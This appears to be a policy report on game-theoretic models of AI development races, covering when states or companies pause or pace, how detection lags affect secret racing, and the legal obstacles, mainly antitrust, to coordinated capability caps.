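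Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure the authors base on surveys of AI researchers. If a pausing state wins, there is none. The outcome depends on four variables:

- **The capability gap, Δ**, is the leading state's advantage.
- **The winner's advantage, W**, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
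- **The cost of an uncontrolled system, C**, falls on both states. At C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Technological uncertainty, σ**, is the part that luck plays. When it is small, the state that is ahead almost always wins.

A state that pauses gives up speed but can still win. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). If one state races while the other pauses, the gap Δ shifts by 0.15 in the racing state's favor.

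Joint pausing is an equilibrium when neither state gains by racing while the other pauses. For each state that requires

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. The trailing state faces the larger q, so its condition is the stricter one and decides whether a joint pause can last.

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59. The table gives one state's expected payoff for one value of C below 1.59 and one above it.

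| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 |

A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 per cent of the time. If C is 1, its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.57, which beats the 0.50 from a joint pause, so the pause collapses. Racing is also the better reply to a racing rival, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If C is 2, the payoff from racing against a pausing rival falls to 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.30) = 0.45, which is less than 0.50, so neither state wants to break the pause. It is still an equilibrium for both states to race, however, so the game is an assurance game.

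Once C passes about 8.9, each of the two equal states pauses whatever the other does, a situation the paper calls "safe harmony". In the simple tables at the start, restraint never became the better reply to a racing rival, however large the loss. The results differ because a pausing state in this model still wins 18 per cent of the time, and safely, so pausing cuts the total chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. A state that halted completely would have no chance of winning, and racing would again be the better reply however large C was. The result therefore supports slow and careful development by one state better than it supports a full stop.

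The remaining situation, "subversion", occurs when the gap is wide. With a lead of 0.3, the leading state prefers to pause whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The trailing state pauses only if C is above 3.9. At C = 2 it races and wins 18 per cent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is a little under 3 per cent.

A smaller prize or more luck makes a joint pause easier. For equal states, the threshold drops from 1.59 to 0.81 if the prize W is 0.7, and to 0.76 if the luck parameter σ is 0.2, because a small gain in speed is then less likely to decide the race.

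These thresholds are low compared with the harm most people would assign to human extinction, but governments would act on the harm they perceive, multiplied by a probability they may not accept. The paper argues that perceived harm has been rising since 2023, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. Setting up an institute requires far less sacrifice than a pause, so it is little evidence of whether a government would give up a race.

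### Leads, luck and the number of rivals

The team with the higher score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck and call a race more decisive when a small lead in performance gives a larger chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, which agrees with the May 2026 model.

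Luck also weakens the finding on information. States that learn one another's capabilities compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge is normally safer than private knowledge. They expect high decisiveness where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier AI may fit that description because each model builds on the last, but a contest that depends on new research ideas would not.

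*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a lead is dangerous. In its model, two states gain knowledge over time, and in each period either may deploy the strongest system it can build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits and a clear lead is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it takes the risk of deploying a system it doesn't understand. The danger then falls once the laggard catches up, because it can compete using a safer system. A leader that caps its own capabilities when facing a hostile and capable rival may therefore reduce the danger by letting the gap close, a possibility the ceding argument leaves out.

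In the same model, making a technology safer can also increase the total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their strongest system if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard may wait, and above 20 per cent the leader may too. Safety research that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the total risk. This is a reason to set a cap's standard of proof well above "safer than before".

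Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies rather than states, with each company dividing limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part. Extra resources per firm raise the risk on one side of this cutoff and lower it on the other, so the effect of limiting computing power depends on the number of firms. In the calibrated cases of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, total risk also rises with each added laboratory from one to five, although research spending need not.

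According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of the three economists work, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Rivals slow down because they have less to fear from being beaten, which gives a mechanism for the example Amodei hopes to set. But a unilateral cap works this way only if the commitment is convincing, and Anthropic's rewritten pledge shows that a company can change its own policy.

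### No answer to a breach

None of these models lets a developer discover that a rival has broken a cap and respond. In *Racing to the Precipice* and the May 2026 model, each side chooses once, so a state that cheats on a joint pause faces no later round in which the other resumes racing. The May 2026 paper lists this among its limitations. It predicts that in a longer game pausing would be rational only until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the opponent.

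Stafford and colleagues do let their states choose again in each period. But the race ends at the first victory or disaster, and each state's choice depends only on how much both sides currently know, not on the other's past behavior. So a state can react when its rival catches up, but it can't punish the rival for having cheated.

A conditional cap can't exist when each developer chooses only once, because it requires a developer to see what its rival has done and then choose again. The single choice also explains why knowledge does so much harm in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team that learns a rival is close can only respond by cutting its own safety. In models where firms can respond to one another, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), pacing can be an equilibrium when the risk is high enough, and information about a rival can then help restrain both sides.

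## Models in which developers watch and answer each other

Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated twelve days after Amodei first called for a slower pace. They model two firms that care only about profit and can watch and respond to each other, and ask when the firms would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

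Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the total of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, both firms face a hazard rate that stays level or rises as the frontier moves further ahead, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety methods catch up.

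A firm with capability x and a rival with capability y earns profits of e^(αx − βy) at each moment, where α is the rate at which the firm's own progress raises its profits and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance equally. They discount future profits at a rate r. One of the paper's examples uses invented values of 2 for α, 1 for β, 0.5 for g and 3 for r.

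### Three ranges of danger

Suppose the firms are tied and exactly on the safety threshold. If both pace, moving at the threshold's speed of 0.5, they face no danger and their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. At a discount rate of 3, those profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 time units of profits at the present level. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard rate h, racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + h) in the same units.

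The hazard can vary, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would make racing forever from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. It is an average of the hazards that racing firms meet, with more weight on the periods that contribute more to their expected discounted profits. When danger grows with distance, impatient firms therefore have a lower effective hazard, because they care less about the later, more dangerous part of the race.

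Two cutoffs divide the possible values of the effective hazard. The lower one, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing instead of pacing, and it equals 0.5 in the example. When the effective hazard is below this cutoff, joint racing is worth more than joint pacing. Either firm can secure the racing value by racing, whatever its rival does, so joint pacing can't last.

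The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 1.0 in the example, and applies to a firm ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing from full speed to the threshold's speed, the leader gives up 1.0 of growth in its own profits but avoids the entire hazard for as long as it stays in front. When the effective hazard is above 1.0, the leader gains by slowing even though its rival won't.

The table shows one value from each range. In the fourth column, a firm on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 paces until its rival catches up, then races again. The 0.9 row is the paper's case, and the other two rows are calculated with the same formulas.

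| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows, rival keeps racing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.389 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.340 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.322 | Pacing, but not always racing |

At 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but a leader that slows against a rival that always races earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. The rival closes the gap of 0.1 at a relative speed of 0.5, so the slowdown lasts 0.2 time units. During that time, the two firms' progress has offsetting effects on the leader's profits, which stay constant and are worth (1 − e^(−0.6))/3 = 0.150. The firms are then level and race, which is worth 0.345, or 0.189 after discounting for the wait. The total of 0.340 is slightly less than the leader would earn by racing at once, because the short safe period doesn't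 quite make up for losing its lead.

If the rival paces once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth 0.370. The leader therefore risks about 0.005 to gain 0.025, so slowing is the better choice if it thinks its rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to join in. The paper does not calculate this threshold, but it follows from the paper's payoffs. The threshold is much lower than those in the simple assurance games earlier, because the leader can use its lead to find out how its rival will respond. A firm level with its rival has no lead to use, so if it slows and its rival doesn't, the rival sets the frontier and the danger is as great as before.

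Statements by the companies' leaders fit the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. When an interviewer asked him in January whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. One would expect people in an assurance game to say this, though a company that meant to race whatever happened could say the same thing without giving anything up.

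In the highest of the three ranges, Fudenberg and Koh show that racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader on the threshold would do better to slow down. They do not show that every equilibrium is then safe. Even the pacing strategy leads to safety only if the frontier starts close enough to the threshold. A firm above the threshold must wait, in danger and without growth, for safety to catch up, and if the wait is too long, it prefers to race on. With a constant hazard of 0.8, the formulas put the limit at about 0.05 capability units above the threshold, a distance that a racing firm covers in a twentieth of a time unit. Two firms that begin to consider pacing after that point will both race forever. This result supports early caps, as Gan's simulations do in a different way.

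### The threat of a return to racing

Firms can also deter each other from racing by basing their choices on what both have done so far. Suppose both promise to pace for as long as both have always paced, and to race forever once either has raced. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. With a constant hazard of 0.8, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing 1/2.8 = 0.357. If a rival would see a departure at once, a firm that broke away would lose about 11 per cent of its value, so it keeps pacing.

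The threat to race is credible because, at any hazard up to the upper cutoff, racing is the best reply to a racing rival, so a firm would carry out the threat out of self-interest. No harsher threat is available, because a firm can always secure the racing value by racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing can last if and only if it is worth at least as much as joint racing at every point. The result holds for a broad class of profit functions, not just the exponential one.

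After a breach, both firms would gain by forgiving it and pacing again, provided the frontier had not gone too far past the threshold. If each expects to be forgiven, the threat of permanent punishment loses force, a weakness the paper does not explore. The firms in the model also never misjudge each other. A false alarm would start the same endless race as a real breach, so an actual agreement would need a way to resume pacing. The punishment could end after a fixed time, for example, though a shorter punishment deters less.

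Firms that cooperate don't necessarily choose the safest path. If they are patient enough (r plus the hazard is less than α), then in some equilibria they take turns racing and both earn more than they would by pacing. Each accepts a period of danger while its rival develops because its own turn will come. An arrangement that the firms police themselves may therefore be stable and profitable but still leave the public at risk.

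### How long a breach can stay hidden

A developer may not see a rival's progress until the rival releases a product. Fudenberg and Koh add this detection lag to their model by assuming that a new capability stays internal for a fixed time, L. During that time, outsiders cannot see it, and it brings neither profit nor risk.

A firm that cheats can race for L time units, the length of the lag, while its rival keeps pacing. This gives it a lead of (1 − g)L, which is permanent because both firms then race at the same speed. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than a limit, L*. The paper gives a formula for the limit but no number for this example, so the calculation below is this report's own.

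Take a constant hazard of 0.8 with the other values unchanged. While the cheat is hidden, the cheater's progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 and its pacing rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.5. Discounting takes off 3 and the hazard 0.8, so the value of each later moment shrinks at a rate of 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. After discovery the rival races too, and the rate becomes 2.8. Cheating is therefore worth

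B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.3L))/2.3 + e^(−2.3L)/2.8

which simplifies to 0.4348 − 0.0776 × e^(−2.3L). Pacing is worth 0.4. The two are equal when e^(−2.3L) = 0.448, which gives

L* = 0.803/2.3 ≈ 0.35

At that lag, the cheater ends up 0.175 capability units ahead, and its profits are permanently 19 per cent higher than if its rival had kept level, which is just enough to offset the danger of the race. The same calculation for other hazards gives the following limits.

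| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

Firms can tolerate slower detection when the race is more dangerous. At a hazard only slightly above the lower cutoff, even brief secrecy breaks the arrangement. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, racing would leave a firm no better off even if its rival never found out, so no threat is needed to sustain pacing. But joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard in this version of the model, because a firm that starts level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down.

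These limits can't be converted into months. If a time unit were a year, 0.35 would be about four months, but a discount rate of 3 would then mean that a firm valued a dollar of next year's profit at five cents today. No large company is that impatient. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 raises the limit to 0.82. Patience, danger and fast detection all help pacing to last, but the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

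Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through evaluators embedded in the company. In their model, a firm does this out of self-interest, because it can't get its rival to pace itself if the rival suspects it of racing in secret. The usual argument for openness is instead that the public deserves to know.

### Why seeing rivals can help or hurt

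In *Racing to the Precipice*, public knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team that finds its rival close can respond only by cutting its own safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, public knowledge makes restraint possible. The results are compatible because firms in the two models learn different things and can respond in different ways.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, but chance has already determined those capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability is the sum of past speeds, so a firm that watches its rival's capability over time also learns whether the rival has been racing. The firm can then respond, and the rival knows this before deciding whether to cheat. The most important effect of visibility is therefore to deter cheating.

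The two models also differ on how dangerous it is for rivals to be level. A near-tie is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' race, whereas under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy both firms settle into a tie at the threshold, and the danger is that one pulls ahead unseen.

A third kind of information is the rule a rival follows. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies computer programs that play the prisoner's dilemma with full or partial information about each other's code. These programs can reach cooperative equilibria that don't exist in the ordinary game. In the paper's experiments, more transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that could last and the amount that emerged when successful programs multiplied. The competitor clauses in company safety policies are a crude version of a published rule, but companies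 can reinterpret or rewrite them. Similarly, a program that could edit itself after its opponent had read it would be much harder to cooperate with.

### Developers that imitate success

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model calculate the consequences of everything they do. Evolutionary game theory instead models a population of players who copy whichever strategies have been earning more. *To regulate or not* (2019) applied it to an AI race in which each developer always follows safety precautions, never follows them, or decides based on what its rival does. At each step, unsafe developers also risk being found out, which represents a simple form of regulation.

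Later papers describe the payoffs in detail. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two developers share a market benefit each round in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays for its precautions, while an unsafe one moves at a faster speed, s, and pays nothing. There is also a prize for finishing. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two safe developers split the prize, but an unsafe developer competing against a safe one takes all of it and gets it sooner.

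In a simplified case, the prize is worth far more than the market benefit, unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and each unsafe developer loses everything with probability q. If the whole prize at safe speed is worth 1 per round, two safe developers get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.75 × (1 − q) each, so everyone is better off with safety once q exceeds about 33 per cent. But in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a safe developer averages 0.25, because it wins nothing against unsafe rivals, and an unsafe one averages 1.125 × (1 − q). Safe conduct then spreads only if q exceeds about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would all be better off safe, but imitation makes them unsafe.

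The literature generally finds the same pattern. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a review, describes three regions. When risk is high, safe conduct wins without intervention. When risk is low, fast development is both better and more successful. In between, safety is better for everybody but loses to fast development, and only this region needs regulation. The regions resemble Fudenberg and Koh's ranges, but the prediction for the middle one is more pessimistic. Fudenberg and Koh's firms may coordinate on pacing there, whereas developers that start from a mixed population and copy the more profitable strategy drift into racing.

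Retaliation is also a weaker deterrent when a single winner takes the prize. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, and whoever is ahead when the race ends wins a prize of 100. Suppose one company plays safe at first and then copies its rival's last move. A rival that always plays unsafe gains half a step in the first round and keeps that lead, because both companies play unsafe from then on. The rival wins the prize even though the copying company retaliated as quickly as it could. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, being half a step ahead raises profits only modestly, so prompt retaliation removes most of the gain from cheating. The tolerable detection lag would shrink to almost nothing if the first company to reach some capability took everything.

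The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses the same kind of race, and its title states the main finding. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, followers also race whenever they are behind, but this does no harm because only the frontier creates danger. In the experiment, each player's unsafe moves create its own risk. The difference matters for conditional caps because, if a laggard catching up at full speed is dangerous in itself, a leader that waits for it gains less safety than *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies.

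*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing every unsafe developer can reduce total welfare in a short race, because it also stops fast development that was worth its risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) instead models developers who may promise each other to act safely. Only those who break such a promise are punished, so developers who never promised can go on innovating. The paper compares punishment that does the punisher little harm with punishment that slows both sides equally. A company that answers a rival's breach by racing is closer to the second kind, since it bears the danger too.

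### Changing the assumptions

The results in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depend heavily on the speed of safety progress, which the firms can't affect. If the threshold rises at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs go from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.9 and 1.8, and at a constant hazard of 0.8 only racing can last. If it rises at 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and always racing fails at the same hazard. Firms give up little by holding back when safety methods improve quickly, and a great deal when they hardly improve. Even so, when the hazard rises steadily with distance, a racing equilibrium can survive however close safety progress comes to full speed.

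A firm could presumably speed up safety research by spending more on it, which would make pacing easier for both firms. But both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have the same threshold, so each would benefit from the other's spending and might leave the work to its rival. The countries in Gan's model and the companies in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model do choose how much to spend on safety, but neither model makes the result a common threshold that rivals pace against. A collective cap that included a safety budget would address the problem of firms relying on each other's safety spending, which Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't face.

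A disaster in the model ends all profits for both firms, which gives them a strong selfish reason to be careful. If each disaster instead halved a firm's profits, a constant hazard of 0.8 would have the same effect on expected profits as a hazard of 0.4 that ends them. A hazard of 0.4 is below the lower cutoff, so firms would race. A company that expects to survive its accidents, because insurers, governments or the public will bear most of the damage, would behave the same way. Liability and concern for the public would make firms more careful, since the model's firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they took some of society's losses into account.

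The model also lets firms develop at any speed between 0 and 1, but a company can't train a large AI model at exactly half speed, and its capability jumps when a training run succeeds. With a constant hazard of 0.8, a jump that landed more than 0.05 above the threshold would make both firms abandon pacing. To be safe from this, they would have to stop well short of the threshold, so they would need to know where it was. In the model, they know this exactly and at no cost. However, the model also treats development as free, whereas a real company saves some money by postponing a training run, so pausing is a little more attractive than the model implies.

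The two-firm results don't describe a field of five or six companies, because extra rivals have two opposing effects. A leader's lone slowdown lasts only until the nearest rival catches up, so it gains less time in a crowded field. If the runner-up is 0.02 behind instead of 0.1, the safe period is 0.04 time units instead of 0.2. But a joint race also becomes less profitable if each extra rival reduces a firm's profits. If a third firm lowered profits at the same rate as the second, the profits of all three would stop growing when they raced. Extending the lag formula to this case raises the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.8 from 0.35 to 0.49. That extension is not in the paper, and it assumes that every firm watches every other equally well. Any company whose lag exceeded the limit would have reason to cheat.

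One result in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never restart, and stopping ends the danger from further development. If every firm sees every stop immediately, none goes beyond the point where it would rather stop than pull ahead of rivals frozen at its own level. The last firm still running would stop there, so the one before it can stop safely, and so on back to the first. This chain of reasoning depends on firms learning of each stop instantly. Fudenberg and Koh also suspect that it may weaken if the runners-up add to the danger as well as the leader, because a firm that stops then makes the race safer for the others and may encourage them to continue longer.

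### A rival that doesn't care

A threat to race deters only a rival that fears a race. Suppose one of two firms treats the hazard of 0.8 as if it were 0.4, because it doubts the danger or doesn't expect to bear the harm. It will race whatever the other does. The careful firm sees 0.8, which is below its upper cutoff, so its best reply is to race as well. One indifferent firm is enough to cause a race that the other would have avoided. If the careful firm saw a hazard above 1.0 and was ahead, it would slow down, but only until it lost its lead, after which the indifferent firm would set the frontier.

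More often, a firm isn't sure what its rival is like. *Racing to Ruin* models this case by assuming that a firm may be a type that never stops. If a firm thinks its rival is very probably that type, it races, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it trusts its rival more, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. With still more trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two firms willing to stop will probably do so.

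The firms can need very little trust in each other. In the paper's example, if news travelled instantly, a firm that thought there was about a 5 per cent chance of its rival following would be willing to stop first. The example favours restraint because the firms are patient (a discount rate of 0.1), the hazard is twice as large as the gain from racing, and a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as a race.

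Doubt about the rival also limits the benefits of visibility. In this model, both firms can stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears. Faster news makes stopping first safer, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it undermines the agreed date, because each firm can race briefly past it, check that the other has stopped, and only then stop. When news is slow, waiting to check is dangerous, and a firm that is willing to stop at all does better to stop on time.

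In the paper's example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a rival's actions takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive on average, the firms can stop together on an agreed date, although they may also race forever. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they race forever in every equilibrium. Below 0.56 units, stopping becomes possible again because it is worthwhile for a firm to stop first. An inspection system that cut the average delay from three units to one would therefore remove the firms' only way of stopping, while one that cut it to half a unit would give them a more reliable way. If the chance that a rival is willing to stop is instead 50 per cent and the average delay is 0.56 units, the chance that two willing firms both race forever is below 1 per cent in every equilibrium.

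## Common caps for companies, by agreement or by law

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models restrain each other without a formal agreement. Real companies could agree in advance on what should make them stop and when they may resume, which would reduce the risk of one misreading another. But they would still have to keep the agreement, and making it might be illegal in the United States. A statute would solve both problems if a legislature passed it and an agency enforced it.

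### How a coordinated pause would work

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that every developer test its models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the other developers, which pause related work. Researchers then study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place. The developers resume work only when they meet set safety thresholds.

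Under this scheme, a company that finds a danger in its own model stops its rivals as well as itself, so it doesn't fall behind by being honest. This weakens the motive Karnofsky described at Anthropic to avoid bad findings. But it also gives a company that is already behind a reason to want a failed test, even its own, because that would stop the leader for a few months. Somebody other than the companies would therefore have to decide whether a model had really failed.

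Alaga and Schuett describe four ways developers could pause together. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement to pause. They could also submit their models to a single auditor and agree that all of them would pause if any model failed its tests. Or a law could require both the tests and the pause. One advantage of a shared auditor is that it can tell the other developers to stop without revealing what the failed model can do. METR partly fills this role. It has evaluators inside Anthropic and has reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, but it can't order either company to stop.

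An event like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could trigger a joint halt. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, which is the reasoning behind notifying rivals. Anthropic did something similar when it reviewed its own evaluation runs and suspended part of its work. But no agreement required any other developer to do the same, or defined which work counted as related.

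Restarting is probably harder to arrange than stopping. If each developer may resume as soon as its own safeguards pass, each has a reason to hurry its safety work. But the first to finish gets a head start that the others may not tolerate. If everyone resumes together, one developer that is slow on safety can hold up the rest. The companies could agree on a maximum length in advance, but the pause would then end by that deadline whether or not anyone had made the models safe.

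### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

A company that fears pausing alone could sign an assurance contract, a pledge that binds nobody until enough rivals have signed. The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied is an example, since it takes effect only when every competitor has joined.

The required number of signatures matters a great deal. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it races. Every developer loses 8 if a catastrophe happens, and a developer that races gains 1, taken equally from its four rivals.

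| Developers that hold | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to each that holds | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0 | |
| 4 | 10% | −1.05 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 19% | −2.02 | −0.77 |
| 2 | 27% | −2.92 | −1.67 |
| 0 | 41% | | −3.28 |

Without a pledge, each developer always does better by racing than by holding, so all five race and each gets a payoff of −3.28. If the pledge needs all five signatures, each developer knows that refusing leaves it with −3.28 and that signing may bring 0. Signing is also safe, because the pledge doesn't take effect if anyone else refuses.

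If the pledge needs only four signatures, four developers still gain by signing, since a payoff of −1.05 is better than −3.28. The fifth prefers to stay out and race, because its payoff is then 0.20 instead of 0. The chance of catastrophe is then 10 per cent. Each further reduction in the number of required signatures leaves another developer outside and increases the danger.

This favours requiring every company to join, but then a single company that doubts the danger can block the whole arrangement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, some of which have never ratified it. Four AI developers could instead start a pledge and then press a fifth to join, for example through customers or governments.

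The pledge removes only the fear of being the first to stop. Once all five have signed, a developer that secretly races still earns 0.20 instead of 0, so the signatories need a penalty larger than 0.20 and must detect violations soon enough for it to matter.

### The antitrust obstacle

Alaga and Schuett single out antitrust law among the obstacles to their scheme. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A joint promise not to train models above a certain level looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

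Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In the 1970s, an American society of engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and competitors may not decide otherwise. AI developers who defended a common cap by saying that competition made their products dangerous would be making much the same argument.

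Agreements about technology can also be illegal. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A court might treat a capability cap differently because it would slow down the danger rather than the safeguards, but nobody has tested this.

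| Agreement between competing developers | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Not to train or release models above a set capability | Very risky, because it limits what competitors produce |
| To release new models no earlier than a common date | Very risky, for the same reason |
| To use one auditor, with each company deciding alone how to respond | Less risky |
| To develop common safety tests | Courts usually weigh benefits against harms |
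| To warn each other about security incidents | Low risk if the warnings leave out prices and product plans |
| To lobby together for a law that caps everyone | Generally protected |

A company can lawfully cap itself, but publicly offering to do so if its rivals do the same may be a legal problem. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors on a call how the company would raise prices if its competitor cooperated. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although no agreement followed. A well-drafted conditional cap names the competitors and the evidence it requires, so it could look like a similar invitation.

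Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing for triple damages. Companies can also register a joint research or standards body under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits damages and guarantees that courts will weigh the benefits. Neither route suits an outright agreement to stop development.

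The government could also sponsor the agreement. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits if they join a voluntary agreement that the government organises for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An agreement to cap AI capabilities would be a new use of a law meant to secure supplies, and it would need the president's support. Congress could instead exempt AI safety agreements from antitrust law, or make an agreement unnecessary by imposing the cap itself.

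### From the employees' letter to the White House Accord

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a cap. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Common knowledge is valuable in an assurance game, but the signatures do not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

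Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with continuous access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

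The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Evaluators could shorten the detection lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if they report something to the other companies. A monthly statement that no training run had passed an agreed threshold might be enough, and would reveal little else.

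Anthropic committed to the first step alone. OpenAI matched the commitment, and Altman said he agreed with pacing the frontier and supported access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Elon Musk's statement that "Dario is right", reported in ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), endorsed the idea without promising to match the commitment. Access has limits even at Anthropic, which withheld much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of its progress from the public for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI.

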